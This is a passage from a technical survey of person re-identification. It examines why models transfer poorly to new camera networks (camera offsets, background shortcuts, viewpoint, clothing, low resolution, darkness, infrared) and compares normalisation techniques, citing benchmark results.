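| TransReID | 43.1 → 52.5 | 29.9 → 34.5 | 67.8 → 66.7 |
| PAT | 43.8 → 52.9 | 24.5 → 29.8 | 54.8 → 54.1 |
| SOLIDER | 72.4 → 79.2 | 53.9 → 58.7 | 77.1 → 77.0 |

All three models gain five to nine points on unfamiliar cameras and lose slightly on the cameras they were trained on. The most likely explanation is that training had fitted them to cancel the offsets of MSMT17's 15 cameras, which does not help with the offsets of other cameras.

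PAT reaches 81.5% on Market-1501 when trained on that dataset, and about 38 points less when trained on MSMT17. Normalisation recovers nine of those points, or about a quarter of the loss. This fraction is a rough estimate because the 81.5% comes from a different paper.

Most of the benefit comes from subtracting each camera's average. On CUHK03, this alone raised the mAP of another model, TransReID-SSL, from 27.2% to 34.7%, and dividing by the standard deviation added one more point. Subtracting a single average for the whole dataset raised it only to 27.8%, so the correction has to be specific to each camera.

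Song and colleagues also found that some of the 384 numbers in TransReID-SSL's embeddings varied much more between cameras than others, and that a change of camera shifted those numbers in similar directions for different people. Correcting only the 50 most camera-sensitive numbers gave about half the total benefit, whereas correcting the 50 least sensitive gave almost none. The constant offset in the example of Ana and Ben is therefore a simplified version of a shift that occurs in real embeddings.

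Subtracting an average computed from five images per camera made the results worse. Using 25 images improved them, and the benefit levelled off above 100. A working camera could collect that many in minutes. But the average also reflects who walks past. If one camera films mostly staff in dark uniforms, its average embedding partly describes the uniforms, and subtracting it could remove information that helps match people.

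The correction can also leave much of the bias in place. ISR, a model trained on outside videos rather than MSMT17, improved only from 32.5% to 34.2% on that dataset. Its bias score fell from 30.3 to 29.6, still far above the 19.2 of a perfect grouping. MSMT17's cameras recorded at several times of day and in different weather, so one average per camera may be too crude.

### Backgrounds as shortcuts

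Each rectangular crop of a person includes some of the floor, wall or street around them. If the same background tends to appear behind the same person, a network can use it as a shortcut, a cue that works on the training images but has nothing to do with the person.

Tian, Yi and colleagues (2018), in *Eliminating Background-bias for Robust Person Re-identification*, tested for this by editing the images. They used a second network to separate each person from the background, then made one set of test images with the background filled in with a uniform average colour and another with random photographs from the internet behind the person. The re-ID network, called DGD, had trained on ordinary images from CUHK03 and Market-1501 together. Its Rank-1 scores, in per cent, were:

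| Test images | CUHK03 | Market-1501 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.2 | 79.1 |
| Uniform background | 77.2 | 71.1 |
| Random background | 64.0 | 58.4 |

The people, their clothes and their poses were the same in each row, yet the random backgrounds cost more than 20 points on both datasets. (For CUHK03 the paper's text gives a fall of 28.4 points, while its table implies 23.2.)

The edited images still contained nearly everything needed to recognise people, although software that cuts out a person sometimes removes an arm or a bag. Tian and colleagues also built a network that pools features from separate body regions, and they trained it with random backgrounds behind half of the images. It scored 92.5% on the original CUHK03 images and 91.1% on those with random backgrounds. The pasted images do look artificial, and DGD's unfamiliarity with them may explain some of its fall.

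The researchers then reversed the experiment by filling in the person and keeping the background. A network trained only on these images ranked the right person first for 37.1% of CUHK03 queries. That figure probably overstates how well the background alone identifies a person, because the filled-in area still shows the person's outline and pose, and an imprecise cut can leave a strip of clothing around the edge. The network trained on ordinary images scored 5.3% on the background-only test, which Tian and colleagues describe as much better than guessing.

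These tests changed the backgrounds of a familiar dataset, so they show that models rely on scenery but not how much this reduces accuracy on a new camera network. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2019) tested transfer directly in *SBSGAN*, mainly from Market-1501 to DukeMTMC-reID. They found that cutting out the background improved accuracy "to a certain extent", although faulty cut-outs also damaged the images of people. Their own method fades the background and leaves doubtful pixels partly visible. They also give the model a second version of the image with the full background, because a companion or vehicle beside someone can be a useful clue. That clue may help for a few minutes in one station, but it is little help in identifying the person the next day.

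Newer networks can still respond to the wrong part of an image. *Unleashing the Potential of Pre-Trained Diffusion Models for Generalizable Person Re-Identification* (2025) includes heat maps in which a baseline model responds mainly to the background and barely to the body. The maps cover only a few selected images, so they don't show how common the problem is.

### Viewpoint

People look different from the front, back and side, and each camera tends to see some of these views more than others. A camera above a one-way entrance films mostly faces and chests, while one behind a ticket barrier films mostly backs. In real footage, it is hard to separate the effect of viewing angle from the effect of the camera, because the two change together.

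In *Dissecting Person Re-identification from the Viewpoint of Viewpoint*, Sun and Zheng (2018) used computer graphics to separate the effect of viewpoint from the effects of clothing, lighting and background. Their PersonX software renders 1,266 characters from 36 angles, ten degrees apart, against six backgrounds, and can turn a character without changing anything else in the scene. They trained PCB, the 2018 model that came last in Kang's transfer tests, on 410 characters and tested it on the other 856.

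In one experiment, each query had a single correct image in the gallery, and the researchers varied the angle of that image. Matching worked best when both images showed the same side of the person. Rank-1 accuracy, averaged over all gallery angles, was 93.8% for queries taken from the left and 91.7% for those from the front.

Another experiment removed the nine correct gallery images closest in angle to the query. A control test removed nine at random, to allow for the smaller number of correct answers. Removing the similar views lowered mAP by about one point more than removing random ones. The loss was about three points in a comparable test on Market-1203, a set of real images with hand-labelled angles. Without a similar view of the right person, the top results were often strangers facing the same way as the query, even when they wore quite different clothes.

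A model trained only on left or only on right views did up to six points better than one trained only on front or only on back views. Sun and Zheng suggest that side views train a network to recognise general features such as colour and sleeve length, while front and back views train it to recognise details such as prints, which may be invisible from the side.

Most of these effects are small compared with the 16 to 40 points that even DynaMix loses between Market-1501 and MSMT17. But Sun and Zheng trained and tested on clean images from the same rendered world, and the effect of angle grew as they made the scenes harder.

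Viewpoint seems to matter more on unfamiliar real cameras. Song and colleagues sorted 4,387 images from Market-1501 into front, back and side views and searched them with a model trained on MSMT17, which achieved an mAP of 68.3%. Normalising the embeddings separately for each view raised this to 75.0%, for each camera to 76.2%, and for each combination of view and camera to 80.5%. The gains from view and camera partly overlap because each camera captures its own mixture of views, but normalising for view still adds about four points after normalising for camera.

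### Local people and local dress

People filmed by a new camera network may also dress differently from those in the training data. Most re-ID datasets show East Asian or Western clothing, and a model that learned to tell people apart by their jackets and trousers may struggle where many people wear similar loose garments.

*A Culturally-Aware Benchmark for Person Re-Identification in Modest Attire* (Sedighi Moghaddam, Anvari and colleagues, 2024) introduces IUST_PersonReId, a dataset built to study this. It contains 117,455 images of 1,847 people from 19 cameras. The footage comes from a university campus, a fruit shop, a hypermarket, a mosque and the Arbaeen procession in Iraq, a very large Muslim gathering. Many of the women wear hijabs, and in the religious footage most men and women wear black.

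The researchers tested CLIP-ReID on several datasets after training it on either the same dataset or MSMT17. The last column below shows the second score divided by the first.

| Test dataset | mAP, trained on same dataset | mAP, trained on MSMT17 | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| DESTRE-P (campuses in India and Portugal) | 43.0% | 36.2% | 84% |
| DukeMTMC-reID | 82.8% | 57.6% | 70% |
| Market-1501 | 89.7% | 46.1% | 51% |
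| IUST_PersonReId | 51.6% | 13.2% | 26% |

The researchers say that accuracy drops more on IUST_PersonReId than on other datasets. This is clearly true of the share of accuracy lost, but the drop in percentage points is slightly smaller than on Market-1501 (38 against 44). The dataset is difficult even for a model trained on it, which scores only 51.6%. Some of the paper's results for another model, SOLIDER, look unreliable. For example, SOLIDER scores the same on DukeMTMC-reID whether it was trained on Market-1501 or on DukeMTMC-reID itself.

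The best score on IUST_PersonReId has barely changed since the 2024 paper. In Balasubramanian's January 2026 comparison, which lists the dataset as IUSReID, CLIP-ReID had the best result, with 13.9% mAP.

It is harder to say how much of this is due to dress, because Sedighi Moghaddam and colleagues also deliberately included unusual camera angles, people walking from bright streets into dark rooms, and both summer and winter clothes, any of which could lower the scores. DESTRE-P, half of which comes from India, shows that an unfamiliar population does not always cause a large loss. Transfer in the opposite direction also works fairly well. CLIP-ReID reaches 39.6% on Market-1501 after training on IUST_PersonReId, close to the 41.7% after training on DukeMTMC-reID. If differences in dress were the main barrier, one might expect a larger loss in this direction too.

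The strongest evidence that dress matters is the gap between women and men in the dataset. After training on it, CLIP-ReID scored 36.3% mAP when searching for women and 62.2% when searching for men. The dataset has 509 women and 1,338 men, so the researchers removed men from the training images until there were equal numbers of each. The scores were then 35.0% for women and 64.5% for men, so having too few women in training can't explain the gap.

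Women's lower scores may partly reflect how much of the body was visible. The researchers ran a program that looks for 18 points on the body, such as joints, and called a query occluded if the program found fewer than nine. By this measure, 74 of the 178 queries showing women were occluded, compared with 17 of the 476 showing men. Loose clothing can hide a knee or elbow from the program even when nothing blocks the camera's view of the person, so the occlusion counts partly reflect clothing. But women also scored lower than men among the queries that were not occluded. Plausible reasons include clothes that look alike and differences in where the cameras filmed women and men. Testing the same people in different clothes on the same cameras would separate these explanations.

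### Clothing that changes over time

A change of clothes can also cause a re-ID system to fail, even when the camera stays the same. In a 2024 survey, *Tackling Domain Shifts in Person Re-Identification*, Nguyen, Mirza and colleagues distinguish cross-dataset shift, which is a change in surroundings, cameras and viewpoints, from attribute shift, which is a change in a person's clothes, body shape, gait, pose or age. They found that research on transfer had dealt only with cross-dataset shift and had assumed that each person looks the same throughout a dataset.

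According to *Towards Anytime Retrieval* (2025), nobody changes clothes in Market-1501, CUHK03 or MSMT17, three of the most common benchmarks. Clothing change therefore can't have caused any of the accuracy lost in transfers between them, but it would add to those losses in a working system that searches across several days.

In the seven-month office test by Dominguez-Dager and colleagues, SapiensID's Rank-1 accuracy fell by almost half when people returned on other days in different clothes. Daylight, hairstyles and other things can also change between days, but the cameras and the office stayed the same.

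When people wear the same clothes in every training image, a network can learn to identify someone by a red jacket instead of body shape or hair, because the jacket is easier to see and always works. Training images with clothing changes would discourage this, but they are scarce. In the survey's list of datasets, PRCC has 150 people for training and 71 for testing, LTCC has 77 and 75, and Real28 has 28 test people. LaST is much larger, with 5,806 test people, but its images come from films.

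### Why the usual datasets allow these shortcuts

Market-1501's training images show 751 people, but they all come from the same six cameras. The network therefore trains on only 15 pairs of cameras, compared with 105 in MSMT17. Filming another thousand people with the same six cameras would add more people to the training data, but no examples of how a seventh camera changes an image.

Song and colleagues drew several training sets from MSMT17, each with 11,821 images of the same 1,041 people, and varied how many cameras could show each person. Accuracy fell as that number went down, and fell sharply when each person appeared on only one camera. Since the people and the number of images stayed the same, the loss must have come from showing each person under fewer conditions.

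The identity loss does not discourage shortcuts. If someone appears only on cameras 2 and 5, a network can narrow down who it might be by recognising the pavement under those cameras. Common design choices such as batch normalisation, which rescales features using averages over a batch of images, can add to the problem. Lee and colleagues explain that batch normalisation often preserves the lighting and background typical of the training cameras.

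Camera bias can persist even when the training data shows every person equally often on every camera, so that the camera gives no hint of identity. Song and colleagues trained a model on PersonX, which is balanced in this way. Normalising each camera's embeddings still raised the model's mAP on Market-1501 from 12.7% to 18.8%, so the bias remained. Both scores are low because the model had learned little that applied to real cameras.

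Ordinary tests don't reveal these problems because they use new people but the same cameras. The test images in Market-1501 have the same scenery as the training images, so a network that relies on scenery can still score well. Tian and colleagues make this point about backgrounds, and it applies equally to camera offsets and typical viewpoints. Researchers who identify animals from photographs face a similar problem. *Are We Recognizing the Jaguar or Its Background?* (2026) recommends that they report both a model's accuracy and how much it relies on the background, since a high score can come from the wrong evidence.

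Cross-dataset tests reveal the failure, but they change the cameras, scenery, angles and people all at once, so they can't identify the cause. The controlled experiments can, but their results shouldn't be added up to account for the whole loss, because the effects they measure probably overlap. Each camera has its own background and usual angle, so subtracting its average embedding probably removes some of the effect of the camera, the background and the angle together.

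## How do low resolution and poor light affect matching?

Cameras also differ in how many pixels a person fills and how much light reaches the lens. Researchers usually study low resolution and poor light by training and testing on different people from the same dataset. Their results therefore provide little evidence of how well a model works on poor images from an unfamiliar camera network.

### What a small image lacks

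If a person 1.7 metres tall appears 250 pixels tall in an image, each pixel covers about 7 millimetres. At 30 pixels tall, each pixel covers nearly 6 centimetres. The head is then about four pixels high, a logo on a jacket takes up one or two pixels, and the crop has about 450 pixels in total instead of 31,000.

Re-ID networks need images of a fixed size, so the software enlarges small crops. The usual methods, bilinear and bicubic interpolation, calculate each new pixel as a weighted average of the pixels around it, which adds no information. For example, black and white stripes one centimetre wide on a shirt blend into grey at 30 pixels. A plain grey shirt would give the same image, so no later processing can tell the two apart.

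### Tests with small images

Most tests of low-resolution matching use artificially shrunken images. *Cross-Resolution Adversarial Dual Network for Person Re-Identification and Beyond* (2020) describes a method in which researchers shrink the images from one camera to a half, a third or a quarter of their height and width, chosen at random, and leave the other cameras' images at full size. The small images are the queries and the full-size ones form the gallery. The altered datasets have names such as MLR-CUHK03, where MLR stands for "multiple low resolution".

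These tests are easier than they sound, because methods designed for them normally train on the same three reductions in resolution used in the test, and because the galleries can be very small. According to *Learning Resolution-Invariant Deep Representations for Person Re-Identification* (2019), MLR-CUHK03 has 100 test people with one gallery image each, compared with 5,332 images in the usual CUHK03 gallery.

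CAVIAR, a dataset of 72 people from two cameras, is more realistic because its low-resolution images came from the cameras that way. But 22 of them have no low-resolution images, so researchers leave those people out and use 25 of the rest for training and 25 for testing.

### Restoring the image or correcting the embedding

One remedy is super-resolution, in which a network enlarges an image and fills in likely detail based on its training. If the network is trained only to make images look right, the added detail may not help matching. *Recover and Identify* (2019) describes CAD-Net, a system that instead trains image recovery and matching together, so that matching errors also influence how the network restores images.

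The other remedy is to make small and large images of a person produce similar embeddings. Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Resolution as a Direction*, did this with VPFA, a small network that corrects the embeddings of an existing re-ID model:

ẑ = z + g(z)

Here z is the embedding of a low-resolution image, g is the small network and ẑ is the corrected embedding. Training minimises ‖ẑ − z_H‖², the squared distance between ẑ and z_H, where z_H is the embedding of the same image at full resolution. The re-ID model does not change.

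The idea came from an experiment similar to the camera averaging described earlier. The researchers shrank images from Market-1501 and compared the average shift in the embeddings for one half of the people with the average shift for the other half. The two shifts pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.99. But averaging over hundreds of people hides most individual differences. For small groups, the correlation with the overall shift was only 0.54 to 0.57, so VPFA calculates a separate correction for each image instead of adding the same one to all of them.

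The table shows Rank-1 scores, in per cent, that Liu, Yuan and colleagues list for VPFA and four earlier methods.

| Method | Main remedy | MLR-Market-1501 | MLR-CUHK03 | CAVIAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SING (2018) | Super-resolution | 74.4 | 67.7 | 33.5 |
| CAD-Net (2019) | Super-resolution | 83.7 | 82.1 | 42.8 |
| LRAR (2023) | Shared features | 90.1 | 89.2 | 63.6 |
| IFRSW (2024) | Super-resolution | 92.3 | 93.4 | 52.4 |
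| VPFA (2025) | Corrected embeddings | 94.1 | 94.7 | 66.6 |

Much of VPFA's lead comes from TransReID, the re-ID model it builds on. TransReID reaches 90.3% on MLR-Market-1501 without the correction, even though it trained only on full-size images. On CAVIAR, LRAR beats IFRSW by 11 points and VPFA beats it by 14, although IFRSW does better than LRAR on the datasets of artificially shrunken images. Learning to reverse artificial shrinking may not prepare a model well for images that a camera recorded at low resolution. But CAVIAR has too few test people to confirm this, and none of these tests trained a model on one dataset and tested it on another.

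Restored images can also lack useful information found in the low-resolution originals. *Low Resolution Information Also Matters* (2021) reported Rank-1 scores on CAVIAR of 50.1% using features from high-resolution images, 53.6% using features from low-resolution images and 61.2% using both. On MLR-Market-1501, using both raised the score by only about one point.

### Super-resolution and invented detail

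More recent work has tried super-resolution on drone footage. Endrei and Cserey (2026), in *S3-CLIP*, used DetReIDX, a dataset of 509 people filmed from the ground and from the air at seven sites. They trained a super-resolution network S partly with the loss

L = ‖f(x) − f(S(x↓))‖₁

where x is a sharp image, x↓ a shrunken copy and f the re-ID network. The loss is small when the restored image produces nearly the same embedding as the sharp one. Two further losses compare the pixels and discourage flicker between video frames. After each update of the super-resolution network, the system holds it fixed and trains the re-ID network on its output.

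The baseline used the same re-ID design but enlarged images by interpolation. All scores are in per cent.

| Search | Queries | Rank-1, baseline | Rank-1, super-resolution | mAP, baseline | mAP, super-resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground image, aerial gallery | 89 | 57.3 | 68.5 | 27.5 | 29.2 |
| Aerial image, ground gallery | 5,682 | 31.2 | 31.1 | 37.9 | 37.5 |
| Aerial image, aerial gallery | – | 18.8 | 17.4 | 16.0 | 14.2 |

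The 11-point gain in the first row amounts to ten more correct results out of 89. Overall mAP fell from 27.7% to 26.7%. The system failed on images as small as 6 by 6 pixels and sometimes made blur and compression marks worse. Training and testing both used DetReIDX, so the experiment does not show whether super-resolution would help on other cameras.

A restored image may also show details that the person never had. Endrei and Cserey warn that such details could lead to wrong identifications in police work and cast doubt on the image as evidence. *Collaborative Feature Aggregation for Face Super-Resolution and Robust Re-Identification* (2026), for example, reports results on MARS, a collection of video clips, and describes its restored images as clearer than the real ones they were meant to reproduce. Some of the extra detail may have come from other frames, since the method combines several,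 but a viewer can't tell whether the camera recorded a particular detail, such as a fold in a sleeve, or the network generated it.

### How light changes the colour of clothes

Poor light changes the colours a camera records. Cameras usually store each pixel as red, green and blue values from 0 to 255. In a dark image, black, navy and dark brown all end up close to zero, and rounding removes much of the remaining difference. In an overexposed image, pale colours all reach 255. A lamp can also add a colour cast. Under a lamp that gives half the usual green light and a quarter of the blue, a white shirt normally recorded as (200, 200, 200) becomes (200, 100, 50), which is how an orange shirt might be recorded in daylight.

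Noise also makes matching harder in poor light. Light arrives as separate photons, and a count that averages n varies randomly by about √n. A pixel that receives 10,000 photons is typically off by 1%, while one that receives 100 is off by 10%. Brightening the image afterwards magnifies these errors along with the colours.

Chen, Wang and Zheng (2021), in *Benchmarks for Corruption Invariant Person Re-identification*, measured how much such changes matter. They applied 20 types of damage to Market-1501 test images, each at five strengths, and searched them with a model they had designed to withstand damage. These are some of its mAP scores:

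| Damage | mAP |
|---|---|
| None | 84.0% |
| Zoom blur | 71.8% |
| Pixelation | 66.0% |
| Brightness | 61.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 31.4% |
| Fog | 24.8% |
| Contrast | 19.3% |
| Saturation | 18.4% |

Changes to colour harmed matching the most, which suggests that the model relied heavily on colour. The comparison is rough because a given amount of blur has no exact equivalent change in saturation.

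Those scores come from training and testing on Market-1501, but Chen and colleagues also tested models on MSMT17 after training them on Market-1501. A model's mAP on MSMT17 correlated strongly with its mAP on damaged Market-1501 images (0.97) but only weakly with its mAP on undamaged ones (0.22). Resistance to damage and success on new cameras may both depend on the network's design, so the correlation doesn't prove that improving one will improve the other. It does suggest that testing on damaged images is an easy way to choose between models before a cross-dataset test.

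The researchers tested taking the embedding from before the normalising layer that Luo and colleagues placed between the two training losses. This raised mAP on damaged images from 15.3% to 18.2% but lowered it on clean images from 85.5% to 79.6%. The researchers attribute this to the layer storing statistics of the clean training images, which do not fit damaged ones.

### Simulated changes in light

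Standard datasets contain little variation in light. From the frame numbers in the file names, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Illumination-Adaptive Person Re-identification*, worked out that the cameras recorded Market-1501 in about one hour and DukeMTMC-reID in about two. They created more variation by giving each image one of nine light levels, using a gamma adjustment:

I′ = I^γ

Here I is the value of one colour channel, from 0 to 1. With γ = 2, a value of 0.5 falls to 0.25, while 0 and 1 stay the same. The researchers adjusted red, green and blue separately, which can also change the hue, and then added noise.

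A ResNet-50 trained on the original Market-1501 images had a Rank-1 score of 88.8% on the original test and 0.4% on a version with simulated lighting changes. It scored so low on the altered test partly because the changes were extreme. Training on altered images raised that score to 66.2%, and the researchers' own network, which learns separate features for the person and the light, reached 73.4%. The researchers trained and tested all the models on images from the same campus cameras, so these scores don't measure how well the models would handle new light in a new place. The researchers also photographed 15 volunteers indoors under different lights, but measured only distances between embeddings and did not run a search.

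There is no standard set of simulated light levels. *Illumination adaptive person reid based on teacher-student model and adversarial training* (2020) made eight versions of each image with γ from 0.1 to 1.5, so its results are hard to compare with those of Zeng and colleagues.

*TAGPerson* (2021) is unusual in changing both the light and the dataset. It trains models on computer-generated people and tests them on Market-1501 images with gamma values between 0.5 and 2. Even this milder range sharply reduced the accuracy of a model trained on an existing synthetic dataset. Rendering the synthetic people with gamma values like those in the test images gave 4.5 points more mAP than choosing the rendering settings by hand. To match the gamma values, a developer would need to know what the light is like on the new network.

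### Real images from the night

*NightReID* (Zhao, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) uses real footage instead of simulation. The dataset contains 53,239 images from six colour cameras on a campus, recorded between 7 pm and 3 am over five nights, some with rain and fog. It has 1,500 labelled people, 500 of them for training. The default test uses 528 of the others and adds 11,811 distractor images of people without identity labels.

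The table compares mAP (in per cent) at night with mAP on daytime datasets. Each model was tested on the dataset it was trained on. The daytime scores come from Chen and colleagues, except TransReID's score on MSMT17, which Song and colleagues reported.

| Model | Market-1501 (day) | MSMT17 (day) | NightReID | Night600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoT | 85.1 | 48.3 | 25.9 | 5.5 |
| AGW | 86.5 | 51.8 | 32.0 | 6.4 |
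| TransReID | 89.0 | 67.8 | 41.0 | 6.5 |

AGW scores 20 points lower at night than on the daytime images of MSMT17, and 55 points lower than on those of Market-1501. Darkness can't explain all of either gap because the cameras, people and galleries also differ. The gaps also don't measure transfer, since the models were trained on night-time images. A model trained only on daytime images would probably do worse at night.

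A better comparison would film the same people with the same cameras by day and by night. *An Open-World, Diverse, Cross-Spatial-Temporal Benchmark for Dynamic Wild Person Re-Identification* (2024) comes closer with a dataset that includes night-time images from colour cameras and labels each image as day or night.

Night600, an older dataset from eight cameras, consists mostly of extremely dark images. Zhao and colleagues used exposure gain for the NightReID dataset, which brightens the picture inside the camera before it rounds the pixel values. They think this preserved information that people need for recognition and that software could not recover later. This is plausible, but the two datasets differ in many other ways, and the researchers also removed images from NightReID that people could not tell apart.

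Brightening images after recording can make matching worse. Zero-DCE, an existing brightening method, lowered Rank-1 accuracy on NightReID from 65.0% to 62.9% because it magnified noise. A version that also removed noise raised it to 67.0%. The researchers' complete system reached 67.6% on NightReID and 23.8% on Night600. *Nighttime Person Re-Identification via Collaborative Enhancement Network with Multi-domain Learning* (2023) had earlier reported a gain of 7.8 points over the previous best method on Night600, with accuracy still far below daytime levels.

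### Matching colour images with infrared ones

Many surveillance cameras switch to near-infrared at night, lighting the scene with lamps that people can't see and recording how much of that light each surface reflects. Each pixel holds only a brightness value, so the image has no colour. Brightness can also mislead, because dyes that look different in daylight may reflect near-infrared equally well. According to *Color Space Learning for Cross-Color Person Re-Identification* (2024), near-infrared images still show clothing patterns, whereas thermal cameras, which record heat, lose most of the texture.

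Visible-infrared matching uses a colour image to search a gallery of infrared images, or the reverse. A common network design has separate early layers for each kind of image, followed by shared layers. The network is trained on labelled images of the same people in both forms, so the triplet loss can take an infrared image as the anchor, a colour image of the same person as the positive and a colour image of someone else as the negative. This pushes the network towards features visible in both kinds of image, such as body shape, hair length and the outline of a bag.

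The most widely used test is SYSU-MM01, which has images of 491 people from four colour cameras and two near-infrared ones. *BIT* (2026) describes a split of 395 people for training and 96 for testing, with 3,803 infrared queries searched against a gallery of 301 colour images. Researchers average the scores over ten random galleries. An "all-search" covers both indoor and outdoor cameras, while an "indoor-search" covers only the indoor ones.

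Chen and colleagues found that AGW had a Rank-1 score of 47.5% and an mAP of 47.7% in the all-search test on SYSU-MM01. The same model's Rank-1 score was 75.2% on MSMT17, where every image is in colour, although the gallery was about 270 times as large. Damage to the colour images in SYSU-MM01 reduced the model's mAP from 47.7% to 30.0%.

RegDB, a thermal dataset of 412 people, is easier. *Robust Duality Learning for Unsupervised Visible-Infrared Person Re-Identification* (2025) explains that RegDB's two cameras are aligned, so both show people in similar poses and from similar distances. AGW scores 75.8% Rank-1 accuracy on RegDB when searching thermal images with colour ones. The same paper uses LLCM, a newer set of 1,064 people filmed by nine cameras in dim places.

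Some recent methods learn without identity labels. *Prototype Matters* (2026) reports a Rank-1 score 0.9 points above a recent competitor's on SYSU-MM01 and a gain of 4.4 points over the previous best unlabelled method on RegDB. These gains, like AGW's scores, come from training and testing within one dataset. Lee and colleagues note that visible-infrared matching has traditionally been studied separately from transfer to new networks.

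New datasets combine infrared images with other difficulties. NTU-Corridor, introduced in *Color Space Learning for Cross-Color Person Re-Identification*, has only 128 people but 136 cameras, so it has far more variation between cameras than SYSU-MM01. *AG-VPReID.VIR* (2025) adds drone footage, and *Towards Anytime Retrieval* introduces 135,000 colour and infrared images that show people in different clothes over 21 months.

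### Recognising people from hundreds of metres away

People filmed at long range appear both small and blurred. Warm air bends light unevenly, which makes them seem to ripple. A camera on a tower or drone captures mainly the head and shoulders. BRIAR, a programme run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA, funds work on these conditions. According to *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025), the programme aims to recognise people from 300 metres or more, through disturbed air, or from steep angles.

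*FarSight* (2023) describes an early version of the programme's dataset, with 1,055 people, more than 350,000 images and 1,300 hours of video. By 2025, the training data covered 3,194 people, some filmed from as far away as 1,000 metres or from angles of up to 50 degrees. People changed clothes between recordings, which makes clothing colour much less useful for matching.

Liu, Chimitt and colleagues (2025), in *Person Recognition at Altitude and Range*, tested a newer version of the FarSight system on this data. The system gives separate similarity scores for face, body shape and gait (the way a person walks), then combines them, giving less weight to scores based on poor images. Gait is useful at long range because a video can show the rhythm and width of someone's steps even when the face is blurred.

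The test included 424 people to find and 675 distractors. The gallery held good indoor images and videos, while the queries were outdoor videos taken from far away or at a steep angle. Rank-20 is the share of searches in which the right person was among the top 20 candidates. The other measure is the share of enrolled people the system missed when its threshold allowed false alarms in 1% of searches for people not in the gallery.

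| Cue | Rank-20, no usable face | Rank-20, face visible | Missed, no usable face | Missed, face visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 42.9% | 80.0% | 82.5% | 57.1% |
| Body shape | 79.1% | 82.9% | 86.6% | 83.1% |
| Gait | 90.6% | 93.2% | 78.3% | 75.9% |
| All three | 91.0% | 95.5% | 69.3% | 44.9% |

When an operator reviews 20 candidates, gait alone finds nearly as many people as all three cues together. Combining the cues helps more when the system must decide whether the person is in the gallery, but the combined system still misses 45% of people whose faces are visible and 69% of those whose faces are not. The first version of FarSight missed 79% and 91% of these groups, respectively.

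The gallery also had ample images of each person, with about 90 stills as well as video. The US standards agency NIST ran a harder test of face recognition in video, with one frontal photograph of each person. FarSight missed 32% of people at the same false-alarm rate, compared with 53% and 66% for two commercial systems and 54% for another BRIAR team. NIST used a different gallery that includes high-quality portraits, so FarSight's lower miss rate in this test doesn't mean that one photograph is better than 90.

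FarSight also restores blurred faces. To limit invented detail, it combines several video frames and trains the restoration network to improve recognition. In a separate test of faces alone, restoration reduced the share of missed people from 52.4% to 49.9% and left Rank-20 almost unchanged.

BRIAR's data is more varied than the usual re-ID datasets, but Liu, Chimitt and colleagues took their training and test sets from the same government collections. NIST's test also used BRIAR data. Neither test shows how accurate FarSight would be with other cameras, in other places and with people who had not agreed to take part.

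## Which training methods transfer without images from the new network?

Domain generalisation means training for camera networks that supply no images in advance. Researchers have tried removing the effects of a camera's visual style from the model's features, simulating a change of cameras during training, comparing images region by region, training on many more kinds of image, and using language. Most of these methods add to ordinary re-ID training, so developers can often combine them.

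### Filtering out the look of a camera

A convolutional network turns an image into a stack of channels. Each channel is a grid of numbers showing how strongly one pattern, such as a vertical edge or a patch of red, appears at each position. Between the convolutions, normalisation layers rescale every channel, which keeps training stable:

y = γ (x − μ) / σ + β

Here x is a value in the channel, μ and σ are a mean and a standard deviation, and γ and β are numbers the network learns. During training, batch normalisation calculates μ and σ from every position in every image of the batch. After training, it uses fixed values saved from the training images. Instance normalisation calculates μ and σ from one image at a time, both during and after training.

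This difference affects what happens to an image's style, meaning its brightness, contrast and colour cast. Suppose a channel has three positions, and a camera records the same person once in good light and once at half the brightness. With γ = 1 and β = 0, the two methods give:

| | Bright image | Dim image |
|---|---|---|
| Original values | (2, 4, 6) | (1, 2, 3) |
| After batch normalisation | (−0.61, 0.61, 1.84) | (−1.22, −0.61, 0) |
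| After instance normalisation | (−1.22, 0, 1.22) | (−1.22, 0, 1.22) |

Batch normalisation treats both images alike, so the dim one stays dimmer. Instance normalisation makes them identical. More generally, if a camera changes every value in a channel from x to ax + b, with a above zero, the mean becomes aμ + b and the standard deviation aσ. Both a and b then cancel:

((ax + b) − (aμ + b)) / (aσ) = (x − μ) / σ

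But the dim values could also have come from a different person in a darker coat, and instance normalisation would make those two people identical as well. Jin, Lan and colleagues (2020) measured both effects in *Style Normalization and Restitution for Generalizable Person Re-identification*. They trained two versions of a ResNet-50 on Market-1501, one with batch normalisation and one with instance normalisation throughout. The instance-normalised version had a higher mAP on DukeMTMC-reID (24.1% against 19.8%) but a lower one on Market-1501 itself (75.3% against 82.8%).

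One compromise is to use instance and batch normalisation in fixed proportions. *Two at Once* (Pan, Luo and colleagues, 2018) compared a network's features for ordinary photographs and for the same photographs repainted in the style of Monet. The features differed most in the early layers, whereas differences between kinds of object showed up mainly in the late ones. The paper's design, IBN-Net, therefore applies instance normalisation to half the channels in each block of the first three of ResNet's four stages, and batch normalisation everywhere else. Without extra computation, it cut the error rate in naming objects from 54.5% to 51.6% on the repainted photographs and from 24.3% to 22.5% on ordinary ones.

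Pan and colleagues did not test IBN-Net on re-ID. Jin and colleagues tested a second version, which normalises all channels at two early points in the network, and found that it added only 1.7 points of mAP when trained on Market-1501 and tested on DukeMTMC-reID. A fixed mixture is limited because the designer decides in advance where style matters, without knowing which channels carry it.

The obvious next step is to learn the proportions. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Meta Batch-Instance Normalization for Generalizable Person Re-Identification*, write the mixture as

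y = ρ (γ_B x̂_B + β_B) + (1 − ρ)(γ_I x̂_I + β_I)

where x̂_B and x̂_I are the batch-normalised and instance-normalised values. Each channel has its own ρ between 0 and 1. They compared several kinds of normalisation in a small network called MobileNetV2. For the first column of mAP scores below, they trained on five large datasets and averaged the results on VIPeR, PRID, GRID and i-LIDS. For the second, they trained and tested on Market-1501.

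| Normalisation | Four unseen datasets | Market-1501 |
|---|---|---|
| Batch only | 59.5% | 67.9% |
| Instance only | 63.3% | 46.1% |
| Half the channels each | 65.3% | 53.9% |
| Learned ρ, ordinary training | 63.1% | 67.8% |
| Learned ρ, MetaBIN | 72.3% | 68.5% |

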